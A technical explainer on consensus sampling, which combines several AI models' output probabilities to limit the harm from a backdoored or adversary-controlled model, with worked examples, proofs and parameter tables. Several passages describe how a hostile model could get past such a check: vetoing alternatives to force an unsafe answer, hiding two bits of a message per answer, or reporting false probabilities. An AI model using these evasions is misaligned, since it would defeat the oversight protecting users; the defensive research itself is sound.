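# Combining AI models through their output probabilities: how to build a safer sampler and where it fails

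## What output probabilities make possible

A generative model produces text, images or other content in reply to a prompt. The same prompt can produce different answers, some more often than others, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. For many models, one can also compute the probability that the model would produce a given answer, even if the answer came from elsewhere. Researchers use these probabilities to combine several models into a single sampler, which returns an answer only if enough of the models could have produced it and otherwise returns none. They hope this will prevent one model with a hidden defect, or one that an attacker controls, from determining by itself what reaches the user.

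The idea began in copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) limits how far a model's probabilities may exceed those of a model that never had access to a protected work, so that models can learn from such works without reproducing them. Kalai, who works at OpenAI, extended the approach to harm in general in a November 2025 talk, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Consensus sampling, which Kalai developed with two cryptographers, draws answers from randomly chosen models and accepts each with a probability that is high only if enough models gave it a high probability.

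### Drawing an answer and scoring one

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where blue, green or clear is a likely next word and refrigerator is not.

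To draw an answer, a program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats with the new probabilities until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. To score an existing answer, the program runs the model over it, reads off the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and multiplies them together. The product is the output probability, written p(y) for an answer y.

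In this example, the prompt is the Walden Pond sentence and the answer is the word "clear", a full stop and the end token. Two invented models might assign the answer the following probabilities, shown with their base-2 logarithms.

| Token | Model A | log₂ | Model B | log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.40 | −1.322 | 0.10 | −3.322 |
| full stop | 0.50 | −1.000 | 0.60 | −0.737 |
| end | 0.90 | −0.152 | 0.75 | −0.415 |
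| whole answer | 0.18 | −2.474 | 0.045 | −4.474 |

Model A would give this answer 18 times in 100 and model B between four and five times. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms, so when the models' base-2 log-probabilities differ by 2, their probabilities differ by a factor of 2², or 4. Programs also use logarithms because the product of many probabilities can be too small to store. For example, an answer of 1,100 tokens with a probability of one half each has an output probability of about 10⁻³³¹. This is smaller than the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold, so the product would come out as zero. The sum of the logarithms is −1,100, which double precision can hold.

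Each output probability applies to one exact string. "Clear" and "Clear!" have separate probabilities, as does every paraphrase. Even an ordinary long answer therefore has a tiny output probability, which means little until it is compared with another model's probability for the same string.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) points out that the number of possible answers is finite, because every answer stops at an end token or at the length limit. Sums over all answers are therefore well defined, but nobody can compute them because there are too many answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 125 trillion answers of three tokens or fewer. Any usable method has to work with only the scores of the answers it draws.

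An unsafe set is any set of answers that someone wants to avoid. A model's risk is the probability that its answer falls in that set, which equals the sum of the output probabilities of the answers in it. The guarantees in this field hold for every possible unsafe set at once, so nobody has to list the unsafe answers or even be able to recognise them.

### Why inspecting the answer can fail

There are proofs that checking each answer before passing it on cannot, in general, prevent two kinds of harm.

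Fred Cohen, an early experimenter with computer viruses, argues in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no procedure can correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. Suppose such a procedure, D, exists. Cohen constructs a program that runs D on itself and acts against the result. It infects nothing if D classes it as a virus, and infects other programs if D classes it as harmless. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists. The theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about most of the programs people write, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for what works well in practice. That is fair for accidental bugs and ordinary malware, but less reassuring when a capable adversary writes the program, since the adversary can look for one that the checkers in use will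 miss.

The other proof concerns steganography, which means hiding a message in text or an image that looks ordinary. Kalai's example is a normal-looking picture of a cat that carries harmful instructions. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) describes a way to hide any message in a language model's response so that someone with a secret key can recover it. Without the key, it is provably impossible to tell these responses from the model's normal ones, and the quality of the text does not suffer.

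Comparing probabilities avoids both obstacles because it doesn't require judging what the answer contains. Suppose the hidden message is 20 bits long and the key turns every text into some 20-bit string. The texts that carry the message then have a total probability of about 1 in 2²⁰, or one in a million, under an ordinary model, but near 1 under the model that plants it. Anyone who scores these texts under both models will find a huge ratio, even without the key. This is consistent with Zamir's theorem, which covers an observer who sees only responses, whereas the comparison also uses the planting model's true probabilities, which depend on the key. The comparison can fail if a model reports probabilities that differ from the ones it samples from.

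The same applies to flaws planted in code. If one model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a program with a particular subtle flaw and two others assign the same program a probability of one in a billion, a sampler can reject the program even though no one has found the flaw.

Honest models also disagree about how probable an answer is, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the answer is harmful. Small disagreements compound over a long answer. If a second model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 5 per cent lower than the first model does, the probability it gives the whole answer is nearly five million times smaller. Methods of this kind therefore reject many harmless answers along with the harmful ones. If they accept none, they abstain, and the user gets no answer.

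### Why agreement is evidence

Vyas and colleagues open their paper with a passage from the 1991 US Supreme Court opinion *Feist v. Rural*, in which two poets who don't know of each other write the same poem. Neither poem is new, but both are original because neither poet copied. The same reasoning applies to planted content. If a model with no access to a secret message would have given the same answer with reasonable probability, the answer can be explained without the message.

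A model can routinely compute the probability that it would have produced a given output. Kalai notes that a person cannot look at a picture of a cat and say how probable it was that they would have drawn exactly that cat. With two poets, one would have to wait for both to happen to write the same poem. With two models, it is enough for one to generate an output and the other to compute its own probability of producing it.

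A short answer's probability can be enough to show that it is safe. Suppose a model's risk, meaning the total probability it gives to unsafe answers, is at most one in a billion. No single unsafe answer can then have a higher probability than that, so an answer with a probability of 0.01 must be safe. Long answers never have probabilities that high, so the argument for them uses ratios. If a combined sampler returns no answer more than R times as often as the safe model would, then summing over all unsafe answers shows that its risk is at most R times the safe model's. Most of the guarantees in this field rely on this sum, and much of the engineering goes into keeping R small without making the sampler abstain all the time.

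Agreement between models offers less protection when the models share a source. Two models trained on the same poisoned data may both reproduce the poison. The prompt can also be a shared source. Vyas and colleagues consider a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even a model that never saw the text in training will print it, so comparing the models doesn't reveal the copying. They think this is the right result for copyright and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. For safety it is a gap, because the models can all reproduce harmful material from the prompt, and the comparison won't catch it.

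### The setting

In the general problem, k models receive the same prompt. At least s of them are safe for that prompt, meaning that their risk is very small, but nobody knows which ones. Nothing is assumed about the other k − s models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* describes an adversary who controls them completely and may give them any distribution. The paper calls these models Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may misbehave in any way.

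With two models, Kalai's guarantee is that for any unsafe set, the combined risk is at most some multiple of the safer model's risk. The user does not need to know which model is safer, and it can differ between prompts. This matters for backdoors, which are defects that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. With five models and s set to 3, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in at least three of them, because if only two were affected, the other three would still be safe on the triggering prompt.

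The method can only use safety that already exists somewhere in the group of models. Kalai says he has no answer to the question of where safe models come from, and he leaves it to other research.

### Rejection sampling

Once the desired frequency of each answer has been chosen, a sampler still has to produce answers at those frequencies. The standard tool for this is rejection sampling, which long predates AI. It uses a proposal distribution that is easy to draw from to sample a target distribution that is not. The sampler draws from the proposal and keeps the draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of target to proposal probability at that point. Otherwise, it discards the draw and tries again.

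Suppose the proposal gives answers a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the target probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The ratios of target to proposal are 1.2, 1.6 and 0. Dividing each by the largest ratio, 1.6, gives acceptance probabilities of 0.75, 1 and 0. On average, 1,000 draws produce 500 of a, 250 of b and 250 of c, and the procedure keeps 375 of a, all 250 of b and none of c. The 625 answers kept are 60 per cent a and 40 per cent b, matching the target.

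The acceptance rate here is 0.625, so an answer takes 1.6 draws on average. With a limit of three draws, the sampler returns no answer in about 5 per cent of cases (0.375³). The less the proposal resembles the target, the more draws the sampler rejects.

Rejection sampling suits language models because it needs the target distribution only up to a constant factor. For example, a sampler can weight each answer by the smaller of two models' probabilities without computing the sum of those weights over trillions of possible answers. It decides whether to keep or discard an answer using only that answer's probabilities. In consensus sampling, the models propose the answers, and an answer gets a low weight if too few of them could have produced it.

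### Which harms the method suits

The guarantee limits risk only to a multiple of a safe model's risk, so it is useful only where that risk is tiny. Kalai illustrates this with a factor of 10. He says loosely that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, might have a 5 per cent chance of working on today's models. Ten times that is 50 per cent, which is too high to offer protection. A well-behaved model's chance of emitting a specific hidden message or a deliberate vulnerability should be exponentially small, and if it is one in a billion, ten times that is still only one in a hundred million. The method is therefore better suited to planted code flaws, hidden messages and backdoors. Jailbreaks are also a poor fit because the same one often works on many models, so there may not be s safe models for that prompt.

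The sampler also misses harm that builds up over many interactions. If each answer has a one in a hundred million chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in a hundred million independent answers is 63 per cent. An adversary can also divide the harm into pieces so small that each is common in ordinary text. Any given pair of bits appears by chance in a quarter of ordinary texts, so a model can hide two bits in each answer while keeping its output probabilities close to those of the other models, and deliver a 100-bit message in 50 answers. Agents that act in many steps raise a similar problem, because each step may be harmless on its own.

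Some harms appear only in the pattern of answers across users. For example, a model might suggest lower salaries to women than to men with the same record, even though each figure may be reasonable on its own. A set of unsafe answers to a fixed prompt can't capture this harm. If all the models have learned the same bias, a sampler that favors answers they agree on will let the bias through.

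## Choosing the rule that combines the probabilities

A combining rule turns the k probabilities that the models assign to an answer into one score. The sampler then returns each answer with probability proportional to its score. How much damage one bad model can do depends on the rule, and the common rules differ widely.

Answers A, B and C are safe and X is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are ordinary models that each have a one in a thousand chance of returning X. An adversary controls model 3 and makes it always return X. The table gives each model's probabilities, then the scores under five rules. The geometric mean of k numbers is the k-th root of their product, and the median is the middle value.

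| | A | B | C | X | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.334 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.0995 | 0.001 | 0.4505 |

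Only the mean's scores add up to 1. With the other rules, the sampler can either divide each score by the sum, so that it always returns an answer, or use the scores as they are and abstain with the remaining probability.

| Rule | Chance of X, rescaled | Chance of X, not rescaled | Chance of no answer, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
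| Minimum | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Median | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.0022 | 0.001 | 0.5495 |

Two of the five rules always return the unsafe answer once the sampler rescales their outputs, even though two of the three models almost never return it.

### The mean

Sampling from the mean of the models' output probabilities is the same as picking a model at random and returning its answer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) compares this to a random dictatorship. If an adversary controls one of k models, the risk of an unsafe answer is at least 1/k, however safe the others are, so reducing it to one in a million would take at least a million models.

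### Multiplying probabilities

The geometric mean falls sharply when any one model gives a low probability. If two models give an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the arithmetic mean is about 0.25 and the geometric mean is 0.05. A program computes the geometric mean by averaging the log-probabilities. Statisticians call the rescaled version logarithmic pooling. It is common in machine learning because, as Lee and colleagues point out, adding the raw scores from which models compute their token probabilities has the same effect.

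*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats the mean on real forecasting data, and suggests this may be because it gives more weight to experts when they call an outcome unlikely. Lee and colleagues also favor logarithmic pooling, but they judge how well a combination suits each member by the expected logarithm of that member's own probabilities. By this measure, the mean can never make some members better off without making another worse off, whereas logarithmic pooling can benefit all of them if there are at least three possible outcomes. Neither argument covers a member that sets its probabilities to get a particular answer selected.

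An early use of multiplied probabilities for safer text had the same limitation. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, set out to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. They trained an "expert" model on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half the annotators had marked. They then gave each possible next token a probability proportional to

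P(token) × (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

where P comes from GPT-2, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert. The exponent α sets the strength of the correction, and they used 2. A token that the expert considers ten times as likely as the anti-expert does therefore gains a factor of 100 before rescaling.

The team tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52 per cent to about 13 per cent. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on one set of prompts and does not guarantee a limit on the risk for any other prompt. The team scored toxicity with an automatic classifier and acknowledged that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities. Human raters who compared the outputs also found the new text less toxic.

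The method also needs examples of the harm to train the anti-expert, and nobody can supply examples of a hidden message they can't recognise. All three models must be trustworthy too. The ratio P⁺/P⁻ has no upper limit, so an adversary who controls the expert or the anti-expert can make the sampler choose almost any token that GPT-2 allows. Liu and colleagues warn that the same technique could be used to generate hateful text.

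### How rescaling turns a veto into a harm

In the three-model example, model 3 gives A, B and C a probability of zero. A single zero makes both the product and the minimum zero, so one model can rule out any answer. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), a paper on combining experts' estimates, lists this among the problems of logarithmic pooling and uses the mean instead.

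With the minimum, the harm comes from dividing by the sum, not from the veto itself. X has a score of 0.001, which is no more than a safe model would give it. A sampler that returned X with that probability and abstained otherwise would be useless but safe. But X is the only answer with a score above zero, so dividing 0.001 by 0.001 makes it certain. If the sampler must always return something, the adversary can force X by vetoing every alternative, without getting the other models to raise their probability for X.

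Rescaling can also make a combination of two fairly safe models dangerous, even when neither is hostile. Suppose answer c is unsafe. One model gives answers a, b and c probabilities of 0.989, 0.001 and 0.010, and the other gives them 0.001, 0.989 and 0.010. The minimum scores for the three answers are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.010. After rescaling, the sampler returns c 83 per cent of the time, although each model alone would return it only 1 per cent of the time. The rescaled geometric mean returns c about 14 per cent of the time.

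Vyas and colleagues use both rules, rescaled, in their copyright method, which trains two models on separate halves of the data. Each protected work appears in only one half, so one model has never seen it. For the minimum, they prove that the combined model's probability of copying a work is at most the probability from the model that never saw it, divided by the sum of the minima. In the example with a, b and c, this guarantee holds but is of little use, because the limit is 0.010/0.012, or 83 per cent. Their guarantee for the geometric mean is weaker, because it limits an average of log-ratios rather than the ratio for each answer.

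Their example shows both rules working well. Two models each return a different memorised text half the time and otherwise draw from the same distribution. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output gives a total of one half, and rescaling recovers the shared distribution exactly, without either memorised text. In this example, the models agree on half of their probability and nobody has designed one to block the other's ordinary answers, but a safety method cannot assume either condition.

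If the sampler abstains instead of rescaling, the minimum is never riskier than the safest model, but the geometric mean can be. Suppose two safe models each give X a probability of one in a billion and an adversary's model gives it nearly 1. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is about one in a million, a thousand times the safe models' risk. This multiple grows as the safe models get safer, so the geometric mean's risk can't be guaranteed to stay within any fixed multiple of theirs.

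A sampler can avoid abstaining without rescaling, but this has dangers too. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a variant of consensus sampling that returns one of the rejected draws if it accepts none. With the three models above and two draws allowed, this variant would return X about 26 per cent of the time.

### When the probabilities are tiny but not zero

A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so the zeros in the example are a simplification. Suppose model 3 gives A, B and C a small probability δ each and gives the rest to X. The table shows how often the rescaled rules then return X.

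| δ | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| one in a million | 0.997 | 0.41 |
| one in a billion | above 0.9999 | 0.88 |
| one in a trillion | above 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The median and the average of the two smallest stay at about 0.0011 and 0.0022 throughout.

The geometric mean is harder to veto with one extreme value because the cube root shrinks that value's effect. But the adversary chooses δ, and differences compound over a long answer. If one model gives each of 100 tokens a tenth of the probability that the others do, it gives the whole answer a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times lower, which works as a veto just as well as a zero.

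Exact zeros also occur in practice. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the k most likely ones. Liu and colleagues do this to GPT-2's output before they apply the expert and anti-expert, so that neither can restore a discarded token. If a program scores answers with these truncated probabilities, an honest model gives zero to any answer that contains even one discarded token, and so vetoes answers that would otherwise have a low but nonzero probability.

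### The median

An adversary who controls a minority of the models can't move the median outside the range of the safe models' probabilities. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem that uses the overlap of the safe models, Δ. This is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each answer. Δ is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no answer in common.

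The theorem applies when more than half of the models are safe and Δ is above zero. For every unsafe set, the risk of the rescaled median is then at most

(sum of the safe models' risks) / Δ

The proof has three steps. Let d(y) be the median of the k probabilities for answer y, and let D be the sum of d(y) over all answers.

1. For every answer, d(y) lies between the smallest and the largest probability that the safe models give. If every safe model's probability were above the median, more than half of all the values would be above it, which is impossible. The same argument rules out all of them being below it.
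2. Because d(y) is at least the smallest safe probability, adding up over all answers gives D ≥ Δ.
3. Because d(y) is at most the largest safe probability, it is also at most the sum of the safe probabilities. Adding up over the unsafe answers shows that their medians total at most the sum of the safe models' risks.

The rescaled median's risk is the total in step 3 divided by D. Since D is at least Δ, the risk is at most that total divided by Δ, which proves the theorem.

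In the three-model example, the safe models' risks add up to 0.002 and their overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.199 + 0.001 = 0.9. The theorem limits the risk to 0.0022, which is twice the actual risk of 0.0011 because step 3 of the proof replaces the larger of two equal numbers with their sum. No other choice of probabilities for model 3 would make the risk higher, since model 3 can't raise the median for X above 0.001 or lower the medians for A, B and C below 0.4, 0.3 and 0.199.

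Kalai and colleagues treat the median as a warm-up because it has three defects. One is that they know of no efficient way to sample from it. With three models, rejection sampling with the mean as its proposal would take an average of 1.5/D draws per answer. That is fewer than two draws in the example, but more than a billion if D is one in a billion.

The guarantee also depends on the overlap of the safe models, which the user can't compute without knowing which models are safe. Using the smallest overlap among all the groups that could be the safe ones doesn't help, because some of these groups include the adversary's model. In the example, models 1 and 3 have an overlap of only 0.001. Dividing the risks by that gives a limit above 1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

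Finally, the theorem guarantees safety only when most of the models are safe. If the adversary controls two of the three models and both return X every time, the median probability of X is 1. The theorem holds for any set of answers, so when most of the models are unsafe and overlap well, it guarantees the median will usually return unsafe answers.

### The average of the s smallest

Consensus sampling avoids these defects by scoring each answer with the average of the s smallest of its k probabilities, where s is the number of models that the user assumes to be safe. Because these are the smallest, their average is at most the average probability that the s safe models give the answer. The total score of all unsafe answers is therefore at most the safe models' average risk of producing an unsafe answer. This bound doesn't require a minimum overlap between the models or a safe majority.

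Rescaling weakens this guarantee as it does the others. Dividing by Z, the sum of the scores over all answers, raises the limit to 1/Z times the safe models' average risk. In the example, Z is 0.4505, so the limit is about 2.2 times that average. If the models barely overlap, 1/Z can be very large, so consensus sampling makes a fixed number of draws and abstains if it accepts none of them. The limit on risk then depends on the number of draws rather than the overlap.

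At its extremes, this rule gives the minimum (s = 1) or the mean (s = k). The minimum tolerates any number of bad models as long as one is safe, but it lets a single adversary force the sampler to abstain. The mean never abstains, but it offers no protection from a bad model.

In the example, the rescaled median returns X half as often as the rescaled average of the two smallest, but the user can't choose the median for that reason without knowing that model 3 is the bad one and X the unsafe answer. For all the user knows, models 2 and 3 are the safe ones and A is an unsafe answer that model 1 makes more likely. The median returns A with probability 0.444, which is 2.222 times the average of the probabilities that models 2 and 3 give it. With the average of the two smallest, the probability of any answer is at most 2.220 times the average that any pair of models gives it.

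The difference is tiny here, but Kalai and colleagues prove that no sampler that always answers can guarantee a multiple below 1/Z. Any other distribution gives at least one answer a higher probability than the rescaled average does. If that answer is the unsafe one, and the s models that give it the lowest probabilities are the safe ones, the multiple is above 1/Z.

Kalai and colleagues note that their algorithm could use the s-th smallest probability divided by s instead of the average, with the same bounds. With three models and s set to 2, this score is half the median. The division matters because medians can add up to more than 1. For example, if three models split their probability evenly between a and b, a and c, and b and c, each output has a median of 0.5, and the medians add up to 1.5.

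Any rule that protects against an unknown bad model must also reject good answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a model that seems uniquely capable could also be the malicious one. They compare such a model to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. They write that it looked like the best-designed option until it emerged years later that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor.

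## Running consensus sampling and choosing its settings

To run consensus sampling, the user supplies the k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and the maximum number of draws, R.

### The algorithm

For a given prompt, the sampler works as follows.

1. Pick one of the k models at random, each with the same probability.
2. Draw an answer y from that model.
3. Have all k models compute their output probabilities for y.
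4. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
5. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio, and stop.
6. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1. After R discarded draws, abstain.

The acceptance probability is g(y)/f(y), where g(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities and f(y) is the average of all k. It can't exceed 1, because leaving out the largest values never raises an average. f(y) can't be zero for an answer that a model has just produced.

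In the three-model example, models 1 and 2 are ordinary and model 3 always returns the unsafe answer X. With s set to 2, the quantities are as follows.

| | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a draw produces it, f | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.334 |
| Average of the two smallest, g | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.0995 | 0.001 |
| Chance of acceptance, g/f | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.003 |

Model 3 produces only X, so a third of all draws are X, but the sampler accepts only 3 in 1,000 of those draws. It uses no information about which model is hostile or which answer is unsafe.

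For long answers, a program has to compute the ratio from log-probabilities. Suppose three models give an answer base-2 log-probabilities of −1,100, −1,104 and −1,120. Subtracting the largest from each leaves 0, −4 and −20, and raising 2 to these powers gives 1, 0.0625 and about 0.000001. The subtraction divides all three probabilities by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. With s set to 2, the ratio is 0.03125 divided by 0.35417, or about 0.09.

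### How often each answer comes out

Each draw produces an answer y with probability f(y), and the sampler accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). The probability that a draw produces y and is accepted is the product of these, g(y). Summing g(y) over all answers gives the acceptance rate Z, so the sampler rejects a draw with probability 1 − Z.

The sampler makes its second draw only if the first fails, its third only if the first two fail, and so on. The probability q(y) that it eventually returns y is therefore

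q(y) = g(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + ... + (1 − Z)^(R−1)]

and if Z is above zero, the bracket equals (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z. The sampler abstains if all R draws fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

The bracketed term is also the average number of draws per request, because it adds up the probabilities of reaching the first draw, the second, and so on. So the chance of returning an answer is its score multiplied by the average number of draws.

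In the example, Z is 0.4505. With R = 5, the sampler abstains with probability 0.5495⁵, or 5.0 per cent. It makes 2.11 draws on average, so it returns A 42.2 per cent of the time, B 31.6 per cent, C 21.0 per cent and X 0.21 per cent.

With two models and s set to 1, Z equals the models' overlap. As Kalai notes, the sampler therefore never rejects a draw when the models are identical and always abstains when they have no answer in common.

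### The guarantee and its proof

A sampler is R-robust if, for every unsafe set U, its probability of returning an answer in U is at most R times the average risk of the s models with the lowest risk for U. The s safest models can differ from one unsafe set to another.

To prove that consensus sampling is R-robust, fix any unsafe set U and let S be the set of s models with the lowest risk for U.

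1. Each draw leads the sampler to return y with probability at most g(y), and there are at most R draws. Hence q(y) ≤ R × g(y).
2. g(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. No group of s models can have a lower average, so g(y) is at most the average probability that the models in S give to y.
3. Adding these inequalities over all answers in U gives q(U) on the left and R times the average risk of the models in S on the right.

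In the example, the two safest models each have a risk of 0.1 per cent, so the limit for R = 5 is 0.5 per cent. The actual risk is 0.21 per cent.

The first published version of this proof contained a false step. It sorted the models' risks from smallest to largest, sorted their probabilities for each answer the same way, and compared the two lists position by position. For example, it assumed that the second-smallest probability for each answer, summed over the unsafe answers, is at most the second-smallest risk.

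An example with two models refutes this. Let u and v be unsafe answers. Model 1 gives u a probability of 0.5 and v a probability of zero, model 2 does the reverse, and both give their remaining probability to a safe answer. Each model therefore has a risk of 0.5. But the second-smallest probability is 0.5 for both u and v, which adds up to 1. The comparison fails because the second-smallest probability comes from model 1 for u and from model 2 for v, so the sum matches neither model's risk.

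The repair is to choose the group S before adding anything up, as in the proof above, and to compare totals for the whole group. With s set to 2, the smallest and second-smallest probabilities add up to 0 + 1 = 1 over the two unsafe answers, and the two risks add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the inequality holds. The theorem is still true and the algorithm is unchanged, but the error matters to anyone who modifies the scoring rule. For example, using the s-th smallest probability as the score, without dividing by s, would give u and v a total score of 1 here, which is twice the average risk, and the correct proof would not cover that rule.

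Some other modifications leave the limit on risk unchanged, because step 1 of the proof requires only that each draw yields y with probability at most g(y). An operator can add a content filter that discards some draws before the acceptance test, provided that these draws count towards R. The operator can also make all R draws, collect every answer that passes the acceptance test, and choose among them by any criterion, such as which program passes the most unit tests. Choosing this way can bring the actual risk closer to the limit. If the criterion ranked X highest, the sampler in the example would return X whenever at least one of the five draws yielded an accepted X, which is 0.499 per cent of the time.

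### Choosing s

The three possible values of s give very different samplers in the example, with R = 5 throughout.

| s | Z | Abstains | Returns X | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.4505 | 0.050 | 0.0021 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.334 | none |

With s = k, the score is the mean, which offers no protection. The formula gives a limit of 5 × 0.334 = 1.67, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

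With s = 1, the score is the minimum, which needs only one safe model but lets any model block an answer. Model 3 blocks A, B and C, so the sampler abstains 99.5 per cent of the time and returns X whenever it does answer. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the chance of an unsafe answer per request, not the share of returned answers that are unsafe. Lowering s never weakens the guarantee, but it can raise the actual risk. Here, the sampler returns X more than twice as often as with s = 2, because it rarely stops before using all five draws.

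Suppose the user wants to tolerate up to *a* hostile models. The guarantee requires *s* safe models, so *s* can be at most *k* − *a*. It must also be at least *a* + 1, because otherwise the hostile models can block every answer by making the *s* smallest probabilities zero. Both conditions can hold only if *k* is at least 2*a* + 1. Tolerating one hostile model therefore requires at least three models, and with exactly three, *s* must be 2. With five models, *s* can be 2, 3 or 4 if one is hostile, but only 3 if two are. Even when *s* meets both conditions, the sampler can still abstain often if the safe models overlap little.

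Setting s too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose only two of five models are safe, each with a risk of 0.001, the other three always return X, and the user sets s to 3. For every answer except X, the three smallest probabilities are all zero. For X, they are 0.001, 0.001 and 1, which average 0.334. The sampler then returns X with probability 1 − 0.666⁵, or 87 per cent, and otherwise abstains. In general, if s is one more than the number of safe models, the average risk in the guarantee includes a model whose risk may be 1. The limit can then be as high as R/s, which guarantees nothing once R reaches s.

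*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* notes that the user must set s at deployment without knowing how many models are safe. For n models, the paper sets s to (n + 1)/2, rounded up, and calls this the weakest security assumption. It is the weakest that guarantees a safe majority, though s = 1 is a weaker assumption. When n is odd, the paper's setting is a sensible default because it tolerates as many hostile models as possible without giving them a veto.

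The effect of s also shows in trained language models. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a language task together with medical advice. Some copies learned from bad advice and the others from sound advice on the same questions. The team then combined the copies in groups of four by consensus sampling with R = 20 and sent each group 80 medical requests. With s = 1, the sampler returned two answers when one of the four copies had learned bad advice and one answer when two or three had, and none of these answers was bad. With s = 3 and three sound copies, it returned 78 answers, one of them bad.

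Removing one model's veto raised the number of answers from 2 to 78, but other groups of models would probably gain less. The three sound copies were trained on identical data and differed only in their random seeds, so they agreed far more than independently built models would. The guarantee is also weak at this level of risk. If the sound copies gave bad advice once in 80 answers, for example, the limit with R = 20 would be 25 per cent. The observed rate of one in 80 was much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and it was measured on 16 prompts with five requests each.

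Narang and colleagues also combined six copies, five of them trained on bad advice, again with s = 1 and R = 20. The sampler answered 89 of 320 medical requests, and two of the answers were bad. Although the assumption of one safe model was correct for this group, the sampler still left 72 per cent of requests unanswered.

### Choosing R

R sets both the number of draws and the limit on risk. In the three-model example with s = 2, raising R has the following effects.

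| R | Average draws | Abstains | Returns X | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.302 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 0.050 | 0.0021 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 0.003 | 0.0022 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 2.22 | below 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.020 |

The limit on risk grows in proportion to R, but the actual risk levels off because the sampler usually stops long before using all its draws. The exact factor is the average number of draws, which is at most 1/Z. A user who doesn't know Z can still guarantee the factor R.

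Lowering R doesn't make the returned answers any safer. In this example, 0.22 per cent of them are X whatever the value of R. A low R helps when the models hardly agree on anything, because the sampler gives up early. With s = 1 above, every returned answer is unsafe, so giving up early is the only protection.

R can be at most the highest acceptable risk per request divided by the risk assumed for the safe models. To keep the probability of abstaining at or below δ, R must also allow at least ln δ / ln(1 − Z) draws, or roughly ln(1/δ)/Z when Z is small. The next table uses an abstention rate of 1 per cent and gives the resulting limit for two levels of safe-model risk.

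| Z | Draws needed | Limit if safe risk is one in a billion | Limit if safe risk is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8 | 8 in a billion | 40 per cent |
| 0.1 | 44 | 44 in a billion | none |
| 0.01 | 459 | 459 in a billion | none |
| one in a million | 4.6 million | 0.46 per cent | none |

If a safe model's risk is one in a billion, the user can allow hundreds of draws, and computing time becomes a problem long before risk does. If it is 5 per cent, the limit on risk guarantees nothing from R = 20 onwards. A user who has measured Z can replace R with the average number of draws, which lowers the 40 per cent in the first row to 11 per cent, still twice the risk of using a safe model alone.

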